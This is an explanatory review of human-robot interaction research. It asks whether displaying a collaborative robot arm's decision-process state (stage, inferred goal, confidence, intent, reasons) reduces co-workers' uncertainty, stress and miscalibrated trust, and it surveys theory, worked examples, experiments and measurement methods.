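# Does showing a robot's decision-process state reduce uncertainty, stress and distrust in people who share its workspace?

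## What a robot's decision-process state is and why co-workers guess it

Manufacturers build collaborative robots, or cobots, to work near people without a safety cage. They are usually single jointed arms. A cobot and its co-worker can reach into the same space during the same task, so the co-worker has to fit her movements to the robot's, mostly by watching it. But watching doesn't show her how far the robot has got between sensing the scene and acting on it, so she has to guess. Its software may still be processing a camera image, or it may have a movement ready to run. The robot's decision-process state is how far it has got, what it has inferred or chosen so far, and how sure it is. Engineers have tried to display this state through light, sound, speech, vibration and headsets, hoping that people who guess less will work better, feel less stress and judge better when to trust the robot.

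A builder and a robot arm might work at one table to build a tower of toy blocks. The pillars are on the builder's side, and the bridges and triangular roof pieces are on the arm's side, so she needs the arm to finish. She places two pillars and waits for a bridge, but the arm doesn't move. It may still be determining which piece she wants, or it may have finished and be waiting for her hand to clear the space. Its path may be blocked, or it may have failed. She can reach for the bridge herself and risk colliding with the arm, or she can keep waiting and lose time.

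The scene is based on a task in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange* (2025). People wearing gaze-tracking headsets built small structures with an industrial arm, which held the bridges and triangles.

### The cycle, and what shows of it

For every block, the arm goes through roughly the same steps. It senses the table, infers its partner's goal, chooses an action, plans a path, moves, and checks the result.

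A robot usually gives no visible sign of what it is sensing, so people guess from what they can see themselves. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) observe in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* that people can wrongly assume a robot has the same field of view as a human, and may then ask it for things it cannot see. If a bridge has slid behind a pillar, the builder may see it plainly and have no reason to suspect that the arm's camera does not.

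Inference takes time, and co-workers can't see it either. The headset in the block task sampled gaze about every 33 milliseconds, but sending the data to a server and getting an answer back took 235 milliseconds on average. The designers treated a piece as wanted only after the user had looked at it for 600 milliseconds, or three matching readings in a row, because a much shorter wait would have made passing glances count as requests and a much longer one would have tired the user's eyes. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) describes a tabletop system that instead tracks the partner's arm and measures its distance from each workpiece.

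A person's actions sometimes reveal too little for a robot to infer their goal, because different goals often begin with the same actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives the example of a cook mixing batter, who may be making pancakes or muffins. Similarly, two pillars may be the start of a gate or a wall. Until the builder does something that distinguishes the two, better cameras will not help the robot arm much.

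The arm can stay still while it chooses an action and plans a path, because both are computation. The builder sees no clue to its choice until it moves, and even then the first few centimetres of a reach may fit several pieces. After the arm sets the bridge down, it stops again while its software checks the tower, and this pause looks the same to her as the earlier one.

A robot can pause for a long time without any hardware trouble. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a condition it calls paralysis, in which a robot keeps planning but does not move, because at each round of planning doing nothing scores slightly better than committing to either of two near-equal choices. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), a study of how a robot might show that it cannot do a task, lists wrong explanations an onlooker could plausibly hold, including a flat battery, a software crash, a robot that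 does not know how to do the job and a robot waiting for permission. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) uses the name "halting problem" for the confusion when a mobile robot stops in public and may be either yielding to passers-by or stuck.

New robots are also becoming less likely to follow these steps one at a time. Hansen and Xu (2026) announced Google's planning model for robots in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* page, the model lets a robot work out its next action while it carries out the current one. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) describes a design in which a slow module reasons about the scene and a fast one produces movement from the latest stored reasoning. An arm with this design can decide while it moves, so the builder can no longer be sure that a moving arm has finished deciding, and can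 infer less from a still one.

### What a display can show

Displays differ in which part of this process they show. The table lists five kinds of information as the tower robot might present them.

| Kind of display | What the builder would get | When the robot can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | A light for "sensing", "deciding", "waiting" or "moving" | At any step |
| Inference | A highlight on the bridge, as the piece she seems to want | Once the software has a candidate |
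| Confidence | "Bridge 70%, triangle 30%" | With any inference or choice |
| Intent | A line showing the arm's coming path to the bridge | After the choice of action |
| Reasons | "Fetching the bridge because you looked at it" | Once there is a choice or a pause to explain |

Real systems combine these kinds of information. The robot in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) communicated the probabilities it assigned to each task its user might have in mind, which conveyed both its inference and its confidence. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot that writes a "thinking trace" in ordinary language before it acts, such as a note to move the gripper left so that it is closer to the clothes. That note gives both an intent and a reason. The robot's developers say that such traces let them predict its next steps, and that this transparency improves trust and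 safety. This is a qualitative observation, though, and a developer reading a trace is in a different position from a builder working beside a robot. Pro2Future's *Adaptive Explaianability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025) argues that the adaptive behaviour of cobots can cause uncertainty and mistrust unless factory workers get clear and timely explanations.

The intent row matters most for reading the experiments. A robot has no intended path until it has chosen an action, so an intent display is blank while the builder wonders whether the arm is still deciding. The display can help her avoid a collision a moment later, but it can't show that the arm is undecided between a bridge and a triangle, which she could settle by pointing.

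Even so, most of the research is about intent. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and counted 172 separate signals from robot to human. Of these, 54% showed a coming motion or action, 16% the robot's own state and 7% its view of the world around it. The rest called for attention or gave instructions. The true share of intent displays across all robotics may be lower, because the review included only papers that mentioned robots, intent, communication and motion. The "state" category is also loose. One of its examples is a screen that reads "stop" or "moving", though a person could mostly see that by looking at the robot. Only 37 of the 172 signals were for a collaborator, someone who shares the robot's task and space, as the builder does. More than half were for an observer supervising the robot.

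A study in which a projected arrow prevents collisions is good evidence that such arrows work, but only indirect evidence about whether people benefit from seeing a robot's decision while it is still being made.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

User uncertainty here means a person's doubt about what the robot will do next. It is easy to confuse with the robot's uncertainty, meaning the probabilities its software assigns to what its sensors detect and to what the person wants.

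*Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the uncertainty between a person and a robot into a loop of six steps. The first three are how well the person can read the uncertainty the robot expresses, how uncertain she is about what she is doing, and how well she can express that, for example by a shrug or a hesitating hand. The next three are how well the robot detects her uncertainty, how uncertain it is about the world, and how well it can express that uncertainty to her, which leads back to the first step. For example, the builder may hesitate between the bridge and the triangle and glance back and forth between them. The arm may register her glances as weak evidence for both and stand still. If it doesn't show its uncertainty, she has to guess why it paused, even though her own hesitation helped cause the pause.

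The loop is a proposal about conversation with humanoid and socially assistive robots, and Leusmann and colleagues did not test it with users. It is also unclear where the builder's main worry fits. The loop's first step concerns reading the robot's expressed uncertainty, although the explanation adds that people who do not understand a robot's actions cannot reliably predict the outcome. The loop does make clear that lowering one kind of uncertainty need not lower the other. An arm can be certain of its choice and still leave the builder baffled. If it accurately shows a fifty-fifty split, she remains unsure of the outcome but understands why.

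Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* that as learning robots grow more capable, ordinary users find it harder to see their intent, because the robots behave in ways that nobody explicitly showed them. What a person thinks the robot has learned can then diverge from what it has actually learned.

A little probability shows why the still arm is so hard to read. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) models a person who does not know some hidden property of the robot, written θ, and who revises her estimate as she watches it act. If *b*(θ) is the probability she gives to each possibility, then after seeing action *a* in situation *s* Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

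*b*′(θ) ∝ *P*(*a* | *s*, θ) · *b*(θ)

The middle term is how likely she thinks that action would be if θ were true. Let θ be the decision-process state, and suppose the builder assigns a probability of one quarter to each of "deciding", "waiting", "blocked" and "broken". All four predict that the arm will stay still for the next half-second, so the middle term is close to 1 for each, and after watching for half a second she still puts each at one quarter. She learns something only if the pause is long, because an arm that was merely deciding would probably have finished by then.

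A display helps a co-worker tell what state a robot is in to the extent that it shows her a signal that is likely in one state and unlikely in the others. Many displays do this only partly. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested a mobile robot that pulsed green for "idle", both when it was between missions and when it was planning its next goal. Its red pulse for an error was much like its red pulse for a blocked path. Even someone who had learned the code perfectly would have had to guess which of two states a green or red pulse meant.

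### Stress and trust

Stress is a person's mental and physical response when a situation seems to demand more than she can comfortably handle. The usual argument that displays reduce stress is that information gives people a sense of control and so calms them. *Assessing Graphical Robot Aids for Interactive Co-working* (2016) and *Dynamic Graphical Signage Improves Response Time in Human-Robot Co-working* both make this argument, and the former notes that perceived danger and insecurity can raise stress, and that anxiety can in turn affect trust. Both draw on healthcare research, where good leaflets help patients ask questions and feel in charge. The analogy is reasonable but loose, because a patient can read a leaflet in her own time, but the builder has to read a light while placing a block. Having one more thing to watch could itself be a strain.

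Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot when she has something to lose if it makes a mistake. More trust is an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a robot arm brings a builder the right piece seven times in ten. If she places whatever it hands her, she will use the wrong piece about three times in ten. If she ignores it and fetches every piece herself, she loses the benefit of the seven correct deliveries and keeps crossing the arm's path. A sensible builder would accept the deliveries but glance at each piece before placing it. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a robot and how reliable it is.

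A good display may therefore lower trust. If the arm shows 55% for the bridge and 45% for the triangle, the builder should rely on the next delivery less than usual, even though a questionnaire might record her caution as a loss of trust. Leusmann and colleagues also point out that a robot can be confident and wrong, for instance when the user's signal was ambiguous. A confidence display would then show a reassuringly high number for a wrong guess.

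### From signal to benefit

Writers on cobots often take it for granted that a robot's signals help the people working with it. For example, *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration* states that sounds, lights and projections can improve operators' understanding and make them less uncertain about the robot's actions. Martina Mara is more careful in her description of a research project on cobots that signal their intentions. She calls the link between these signals and trust and acceptance "assumed" and asks for it to be tested.

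For the light to help the builder trust the arm, she first has to notice it, which she may not do while watching a wobbling pillar. She then has to understand it. Schreiter and colleagues call this legibility, the extent to which an observer interprets a message correctly, and in their study it was much lower for a robot in a museum than for the same robot in online videos. Finally, the message has to improve her prediction of what the arm will do, and even a clear message may not do that. From "deciding" she can infer that she probably has a moment to spare, but not which piece is coming. The theory of situation awareness puts perceiving, understanding and anticipating in much the same order.

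A better prediction can only then change how well she works, how tense she is and how much she relies on the arm, and these need not change together. She may build faster because she knows when the arm will swing past her face, but still dislike the swing just as much. If the arm is slow, she may predict its movements exactly and save no time.

A friendly voice might make people rate a robot as more trustworthy without telling them anything about its next move, so higher trust scores alone do not show that people guessed less. If experimenters measure only trust and a display has no effect on it, that result is just as hard to interpret. People may have missed the display, misread it, or understood it but already been predicting the robot well enough without it.

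## What theory predicts about showing the state

Long before cobots arrived, human-factors researchers studied how people keep track of complex machines, mostly in aircraft and control rooms. Much of the argument for displays is based on their work. The argument against showing everything is based partly on game theory and partly on the time it takes to read a display.

### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

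In 1988 Mica Endsley defined three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and anticipating what it will do in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military teams that include AI systems, builds on this definition. It cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. We can't tell from that count how many studies found no such link, and skilled people may have better situation awareness but also perform better for other reasons.

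A light that shows "deciding" helps the builder only with the first two levels. She has to rely on experience to anticipate how long the arm will stay still. A projected line from the gripper to the bridge shows her the arm's next move. On this theory, an intent display should do more to prevent collisions than a stage display, whose value depends on how well she has learned the arm's timing.

In a model by Endsley and Jones that the National Academies describe, a system may be unsure of its data, of what the data mean, of what will happen next, or of whether a chosen action will work. A confidence display that shows only "bridge 70%" doesn't tell the builder which of these caused the doubt, so she may not know how to resolve it. She can point if her wandering glance confused the robot, but she should move her arm if her sleeve is blocking the camera.

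In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which the National Academies summarise, people decided whether to accept or reject a software agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to a basic display raised correct acceptances by 11% and correct rejections by 12%. Adding its uncertainty as well raised correct acceptances by 2% and correct rejections by 14%, so knowing how unsure the agent was mainly helped people reject bad advice. However, participants were only judging recommendations and did not have to avoid a moving robot arm.

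The committee that wrote the report also distinguishes real-time displays from explanations, which describe why a system acted as it did after it has acted. In fast work, it expects explanations to improve a person's general understanding for next time, while her decisions in the moment depend on the live display. If the arm tells the builder that it fetched the bridge because she looked at it, she learns this too late to affect that choice, but she now knows that her gaze steers the arm and can look deliberately at the triangle when she wants it. The report also includes an opposing view from Miller, who argues that people under time pressure have no attention to spare for reviewing a system's behaviour and would do better to learn about it in training beforehand or in a review afterwards.

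### Grounds for trusting the arm

A builder who fully understands the arm may still need to know whether to rely on it. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that people base their trust in automation on its purpose (what its designers meant it to do), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and its performance (how well it does the job).

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, apply the scheme to a manufacturing robot and suggest what it might tell a co-worker. To explain its purpose, the robot could say that it lifts parts of up to 10 kilograms but can't sense whether she is in its workspace. To explain its process, it could say that it picks objects according to a pre-programmed schedule. To describe its performance, it could report that it places items correctly 90% of the time.

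These statements stay true from one minute to the next, so a supervisor could print them on a card. The theory therefore supports a good briefing at least as strongly as it supports a live display. A live display is worth adding mainly where the robot's reliability changes with the situation. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a semi-autonomous vehicle that has learned mostly from motorway driving and does worse in cities. They call trust that follows such differences local, as opposed to global trust in the machine as a whole.

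Suppose the arm in the block task brings the right piece 95% of the time when the builder wants a bridge and 45% when she wants a triangle. If she wants each equally often, its overall reliability is 70%. A builder who knows only that figure will check bridges too often and triangles too rarely. A display that shows high confidence for bridges and low confidence for triangles would let her focus her checks on triangles, where most of the errors occur.

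That works only if the displayed confidence is accurate. Sanneman and Shah point out that a robot may classify objects well but explain its classifications badly, so people need to know how well it does each. The National Academies also cite studies in which explanations encouraged over-reliance, in some cases without telling people anything meaningful.

### Trust as a sense of control

Neither of these theories explains why guessing should be unpleasant. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation based on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register next. Surprise measures how badly a prediction fails, and uncertainty is the average surprise a person should expect. She can reduce her uncertainty by revising her beliefs or acting on the world. When she moves her hand and feels what she predicted,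 she has a sense of control over the movement.

A builder working with a robot arm depends on movements she doesn't make. In this account, she trusts the arm when she has precise beliefs about how it will respond to her actions, meaning that she gives most of the probability to a few outcomes. If she is nearly sure the arm will bring a bridge after she places two pillars, she can plan the rest of the gate. Otherwise she can plan only a move or two ahead, and she also becomes unsure which of her own moves is best. Schoeller and colleagues connect this doubt about her own moves with anxiety, and conclude that working with an untrustworthy partner is "rather stressful". The builder is then more likely to fall back on familiar ways of working, such as fetching the bridge herself.

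On this account, showing the robot's state could also prevent accidents. Schoeller and colleagues cite research identifying operators' curiosity as an important source of accidents in the robot industry, and they interpret curiosity as an attempt to reduce uncertainty about the machine. A builder who can read why the arm has stopped has less reason to lean in and look. Schoeller and colleagues recommend that designers make the robot's cycle of perception and action explicit, for instance by having its sensors indicate their range.

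This theory comes closest to the full claim that less guessing means less stress and sounder trust, but it is also the least tested. Schoeller and colleagues report no experiment of their own and call the formulation "somewhat hypothetical". They leave open which beliefs have to be precise for a person to trust her partner. The builder might know exactly how the arm chooses a piece and still find its movements ambiguous, and Schoeller and colleagues allow that this ambiguity alone could make the arm seem untrustworthy. They also suggest that boredom may be a sign of relying on a system too much, which implies that a display could make an arm so predictable that its co-worker stops checking it.

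### How much doubt a display removes

Because active inference treats uncertainty as average surprise, it is possible to calculate how much of it a display removes. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the arm can bring any of four pieces, a long bridge, a short bridge, a large triangle or a small one, and the builder thinks them equally likely. Information theory measures her uncertainty in bits:

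*H* = Σ *p* · log₂(1/*p*)

If the four pieces are equally likely, the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions.

Now add a display that names the right piece 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. After reading it, the builder gives the named piece a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Her remaining uncertainty is

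0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 3 × 0.067 × log₂(1/0.067) ≈ 0.26 + 0.78 = 1.04 bits.

Although the display is right four times in five, it has removed 0.96 bits of her doubt, slightly less than half. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the cases in which the display is wrong, because any of the three other pieces could then be on its way.

The display lowers the average surprise, but it makes the one delivery in five that it announces wrongly almost twice as surprising. Without the display, every delivery carries 2 bits of surprise. With it, a correctly announced piece carries 0.32 bits and a wrongly announced one carries 3.91. If sudden surprises cause more stress than steady doubt does, an imperfect display could lower the builder's uncertainty and still leave her more tense.

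She may also have been less uncertain at the start than the calculation assumes. If the two pillars already make the long bridge 85% likely and the other pieces 5% each, her uncertainty starts at about 0.85 bits. That is less than what remained after she saw the display in the first case, so the display has less uncertainty to remove.

### When reading the display takes longer than guessing

Removing doubt saves time only if the doubt was causing delays. Suppose, again for illustration, that a clash in which the builder and the arm reach into the same space delays work by 4 seconds while one of them backs off. Reading the display takes her half a second each cycle and prevents five clashes in six. Let *p* be the chance of a clash in a cycle without the display.

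Without the display, she loses 4*p* seconds per cycle on average. With it, she loses the half-second of reading plus the clashes that still occur, which is 0.5 + 4*p*/6. The display saves time when

4*p* > 0.5 + 4*p*/6

Subtracting 4*p*/6 from both sides leaves (10/3)*p* > 0.5, so *p* must be greater than 0.15. The display has a net benefit only if clashes would otherwise happen in more than 15% of cycles.

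| Chance of a clash without the display | Time lost per cycle without it | Time lost per cycle with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 s | 0.53 s |
| 15% | 0.60 s | 0.60 s |
| 30% | 1.20 s | 0.70 s |

A new builder might clash with the arm in 30% of cycles, and the display would then save her an average of half a second per cycle. Once she knows the arm's habits and the rate has fallen to 5%, the same display slows her by a third of a second per cycle, unless she stops reading it. The result also depends heavily on the reading time. If she can notice a coloured light at the edge of her vision in a tenth of a second, the clash rate above which the display saves time falls from 15% to 3%. Time is the wrong measure of the display's value if a clash could injure her.

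Real displays have drawbacks of this sort, though researchers disagree about how large they are. The National Academies cite work by Endsley and Kiris in which the way a system showed its confidence significantly changed how long people took to decide. One study in their review found that uncertainty information increased workload, while several others found that greater transparency did not increase the workload people reported.

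*Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports a study that varied how explicitly a robot responded to people and whether it interpreted their intent correctly. Participants reported more effort of their own when the robot responded explicitly, but they did not report better grounding, the sense that two partners have understood each other. Grounding was associated only with whether the robot had interpreted them correctly. If this carries over to the block task, a builder would gain more from an arm that reads her glances correctly than from one that announces every reading. Participants also tended to adjust their effort to how serious an error would be, as the arithmetic above implies they should.

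### When an opaque robot is the better partner

*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* takes the objection further. It models a person and a robot with identical goals, so that neither has a reason to mislead the other, and examines whether the robot should still reveal a hidden property, θ. In the paper's block-tower example, θ is the robot's type. A "capable" robot can add any block, while a "confused" one can add only the smaller, closer blocks.

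A transparent robot in this model picks actions that give its type away, even if they are slower or less useful for the task. An opaque one acts in such a way that the person ends with the same belief about it whichever type it is. The two partners act at the same moment in each step and share one reward. The value of being in situation *s* when the person holds beliefs *b* is

*V*(*s*, *b*) = *r*(*s*) + max Σ *b*(θ) · *V*(*s*′, *b*′)

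Here *r* is the immediate reward, and *s*′ and *b*′ are the situation and her beliefs one step later. The sum averages over the types of robot she thinks she may have, and the maximum is over combinations of actions for her and for each type. Her beliefs earn no reward by themselves, so teaching her something is worthwhile only if she can use it before the task ends.

A small example shows how a person can run out of time to learn whether her robot is capable. The two move together along a line from 0 to 2, with a block worth 1 point at position 0 and a block worth 2 points at position 2. In each of five steps, the person can move them by 0.2 and the robot by 0.1. A confused robot can only move left. They start at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that her robot is capable. The far block is 1.4 away and they can cover at most 0.3 per step, so they need all five steps to reach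 it. She would have to start moving right while still 80% sure that the robot can't. The best policy for both types of robot is to head left for the near block at once, so she doesn't learn which type she has.

The example depends on a person who changes her mind gradually. If she could identify the robot from its first movement, she should risk one step to the right. With a capable robot, the pair would go on to the far block. With a confused one, they would be at 0.7, with four steps remaining to get back to the near block. The average reward would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, compared with 1 point for going left immediately.

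In the paper's simulations, too, opacity was the best policy from more starting points when people learned slowly or the interaction was short. In very short interactions, it could be best even with an ideal learner. Transparency was best more often in longer interactions, because there was time to benefit from what the person had learned.

The researchers then tested the idea online with 30 people, who shared control of a simulated car. Participants chose from a menu of actions in three-step passing, turning and parking scenarios, with only their score at stake. They earned significantly more reward with opaque partners overall (*t*(179) = 2.62, *p* < .05), and in the passing and turning scenarios separately, but showed no clear preference for either kind of partner.

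In the second study, thirteen people each built eight six-block towers with a real robot arm and could earn a 50-cent bonus for each good tower. The pair gained half a point whenever they picked the same block and lost half a point when they picked different ones, with 0.1 extra for each taller block. After each tower, participants guessed which type of robot they had worked with. They were right 75% of the time with the transparent arm and 48% of the time with the opaque one, which is no better than chance. Yet they earned more with the opaque arm (*p* < .001), and again had no clear preference.

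The scoring suggests that this result may count less directly against displays than it appears to. The opaque arm chose the same block whatever its type, so its partner could learn to match it, whereas the transparent arm's choice depended on its type. A person who doesn't yet know the type may have an even chance of matching the transparent arm's choice, so her expected score for trying is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, against 0.5 for a sure match. The researchers suggest that the opaque arm's consistency made it easier to predict. Its partners knew less about its type but possibly more about what it would do next, so their user uncertainty may have been lower in the sense that matters to someone building at a shared table.

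The arm also had no separate display, so it could reveal its type only through the blocks it picked. That meant giving up useful moves to inform its partner. A light or a projected label would not use up any moves, although it would take some of the builder's attention. The study is therefore good evidence against making a robot act less consistently to inform its partner, but much weaker evidence against a label reading "small blocks only".

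### Choosing when to speak

If constant signals take up attention and silence causes clashes, a robot could signal only when a signal is likely to help. Suppose ten clashes would occur in 100 cycles of the block task, six of them in ten risky cycles and four spread over the other ninety. Using the earlier figures, a display that the builder reads in every cycle prevents 8.3 clashes and saves 33 seconds, but takes 50 seconds to read, a net loss of 17 seconds. A display that lights up only in the ten risky cycles prevents five clashes and saves 20 seconds, but takes only 5 seconds to read, a net gain of 15 seconds. To recognise the risky cycles, however, the arm needs a model of what the builder is about to do.

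Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a system of this kind called CommPlan. They tested it in a mock kitchen, where a person made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice at the same stations. The person and the arm could not use the same station at once. The arm could tell the person where it was about to go, ask where she was going, or ask her to make the next sandwich at a particular station.

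CommPlan treats speaking as one more action to choose from, alongside moving and waiting. Every 0.3 seconds it updates its estimate of where the person is heading, then compares its options by the reward they are likely to bring. A message counts as useful if it is likely to change her behaviour, or to resolve the robot's doubt about her destination, in a way that speeds up the task or avoids a collision. Against that benefit CommPlan sets a cost, which depends on the time *t* since the robot last spoke:

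cost = 15^(1 − *t*/3) for the first 3 seconds, and 1 after that

The penalty for speaking again is 15 points if it happens immediately, about 6 after one second, and 1 after three seconds. The designers scaled these penalties to the task's rewards and did not measure how much interruptions bother people. They also added a penalty for announcing a plan and not carrying it out, which gives the person some reason to believe the announcements.

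Fifteen participants worked with CommPlan, with a silent robot, and with a robot that followed fixed rules for speaking. Under one of these rules, the robot announced each new activity after selecting it, unless it had just spoken. This is close to an always-on intent display.

| Robot | Average shared reward | Average time | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −312 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
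| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned significantly more reward than either the silent robot or the robot with fixed rules for speaking. The fixed-rule robot did slightly worse on average than the silent one, but Unhelkar and colleagues report no test of that difference. CommPlan spoke more often than the fixed-rule robot, so its advantage can't have come from saying less. It came from choosing better what to say and when, or from planning speech and movement together, which the other two robots did not do.

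The evidence that people benefited is weaker. Neither completion times (*p* = 0.11) nor participants' ratings differed significantly between the robots. Some of CommPlan's messages also told people where to work. A person who follows such a request may avoid a clash without understanding the robot any better, so less guessing may not explain all of the gain in reward.

### Predictions that experiments can test

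If displays work as their advocates suppose, people's guesses about the robot should improve first. Intent displays should then prevent more clashes than stage displays, because they leave less for the person to work out. While the robot is still choosing, an inference display should help most, because a builder who sees the wrong piece highlighted can correct the arm before it moves.

The value of a display should also change with practice, in a direction that depends on what it shows. People have to read a momentary state such as "deciding" again in every cycle, so showing it should help most in the first minutes, before they have learned the robot's rhythm. They need to learn a lasting fact such as "small blocks only" just once and can keep using it, so showing it should help more the longer they work with the robot. A ten-minute experiment may therefore overstate the benefit of showing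 momentary states and understate the benefit of showing lasting facts.

Showing a robot's state should move people's trust towards the robot's actual reliability, raising it if the robot is reliable and lowering it if not. Spoken messages about a robot's state have lowered trust in at least one experiment, but whether that is evidence against displays depends on how much trust the robot deserved. A study that uses only a reliable robot can't show whether trust rose because people judged the robot more accurately or because they generally like robots that communicate.

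Active inference predicts that stress should fall in cycles where the display is right and rise sharply in cycles where it is wrong. Averaging over a whole session could hide both effects, so experimenters would need to measure stress in each cycle and deliberately include some display errors. They would also need to compare constant signalling with both selective signalling and no signalling to find out whether it is worth the attention it requires. Most of the time saved should come from the few cycles in which a clash was likely.

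## How guessing, trust and task performance are measured

A display can fail at any step between showing a signal and producing a benefit, so researchers need to measure how well people predict the robot's actions, how well the work goes and how people feel.

### Guessing

The most direct way to measure how well people predict a robot is to pause the task and ask them what it will do next. If the arm can bring any of four pieces, a builder who guesses blindly will be right 25% of the time, so a score of 40% is well above chance. The answers can only show whether a display helps if the question comes before the gripper closes on a piece, because after that everyone answers correctly with or without one.

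Experimenters often time how long people take to guess what a robot is about to do. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 18 people filled tea orders beside a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected the ingredients that went with that colour. The robot had no light or screen, so participants had to work out from its movement which cup it was reaching for. "Coordination time" ran from the start of the movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. In the test order, where the possible cups stood close together, this time was 33% shorter when the robot exaggerated its reach to one side than when it took the most direct path.

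The faster guesses did not significantly reduce the time taken to complete the whole order (*p* = .27). Videos showed that some people who had inferred the right cup early still looked back at the robot to make sure. Guess time therefore does not measure the doubt that can remain after a correct guess. A fast guess can also have a cause other than the robot's movements. One participant guessed almost at once during the robot's most confusing movements, after noticing that the cups always came in the same sequence.

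People's own ratings are a poor substitute for these tests. Dragan and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "It was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for." Their ratings did not differ significantly between the exaggerated and direct reaches, although the times did. Participants also tended to rate the exaggerated reach as closer to what they would have expected. But when 16 other people watched videos without having to infer the target, about 70% chose the direct reach as the expected one. The participants who made tea with the robot had apparently mistaken motion that was easy to work with for motion they expected.

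Eye tracking detects guesses that people don't say aloud. *Advantages of Multimodal versus Verbal-Only Robot-to-Human Communication* (2023) measured how long people took to look at a target after a robot's instruction. A quick first glance at the right object suggests that the person understood. People also looked at the robot for significantly longer when it added visual and gestural cues to its speech, but this is harder to interpret because the cues could have been useful, confusing or merely eye-catching.

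Another test is whether people can stop the robot before it makes a mistake. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) describes a robot head whose displayed eyes show a reflection-like image of what the robot is looking at. With the reflections, people were significantly better at detecting and interrupting wrong actions. This is stronger evidence than a rating, because people can like a robot without being any better at stopping it in time. Since someone who stops every action will catch every error, experimenters also have to count how many correct actions people interrupt.

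### Time, errors and fluency

A short completion time does not always mean good performance, because a team can finish quickly by giving up. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) includes failed trials in its time averages and warns that lower times alone do not establish greater efficiency. It judges success from the state of the task, separately from what participants say about it.

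It also helps to time the person and the robot separately, as *Effect of Human Involvement on Work Performance and Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) did for a cup-sorting task. If a robot arm accounts for 50 seconds of a 60-second build, a display that cuts the builder's 10 seconds by 2 shortens the whole build by only about 3%, a change that an experimenter who records only the total could easily miss.

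Fluency measures describe how the human and robot spend their time during a task. The roboticist Guy Hoffman proposed four, and *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) defines each as a share of total task time. Human idle time and robot idle time are the shares in which each partner does nothing, and concurrent activity is the share in which both are active. Functional delay is the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's. Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, in *MAD-TN*, add a fifth measure, the time in which both partners are inactive, and explain that functional delay can be negative if one partner begins before the other has finished.

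In an invented round of the block task, the builder places two pillars from 0 to 6 seconds. The arm starts moving at 8 seconds, lowers a bridge onto them and is clear of the tower at 14. Without a display, the builder waits until 13 seconds to reach for the next pillars and has set them on the bridge by 20. With a display of the arm's path, she can see that her side of the table will stay clear, so she reaches for them at 10 seconds and finishes at 17.

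| Measure | Without display (20 s) | With display (17 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 7 s, or 35% | 4 s, or 24% |
| Robot idle time | 8 + 6 = 14 s, or 70% | 8 + 3 = 11 s, or 65% |
| Concurrent activity | 1 s, or 5% | 4 s, or 24% |
| Functional delay | 2 − 1 = 1 s, or 5% | 2 − 4 = −2 s, or −12% |
| Both inactive | 2 s, or 10% | 2 s, or 12% |

The percentage in the last row gets worse only because the round is shorter, so researchers should report seconds as well. The negative delay is also hard to interpret, because a builder who reaches in early and nearly hits the arm gets the same figure as one who judged the moment well.

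Robot idle time has a bigger flaw as a measure for studying decision-process state. It increases in the same way whether the robot is perceiving the scene, is waiting for its partner or has crashed, and a stage display is meant to show those differences. In *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people and a robot assembled four pieces of furniture in about 40 minutes. The robot was idle for 31% of the assembly time on average and the person for 24%, but the robot's figure included the time it spent perceiving the scene.

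Idle time also doesn't separate a person who has nothing to do from one who is hesitating. For *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), researchers reviewed 452 videos and marked the moments when a user stayed still although she could have moved. This stalling is closer than idle time to what a good display should reduce. Marking it takes human judgement, but the two annotators agreed well where their work overlapped (Cohen's κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

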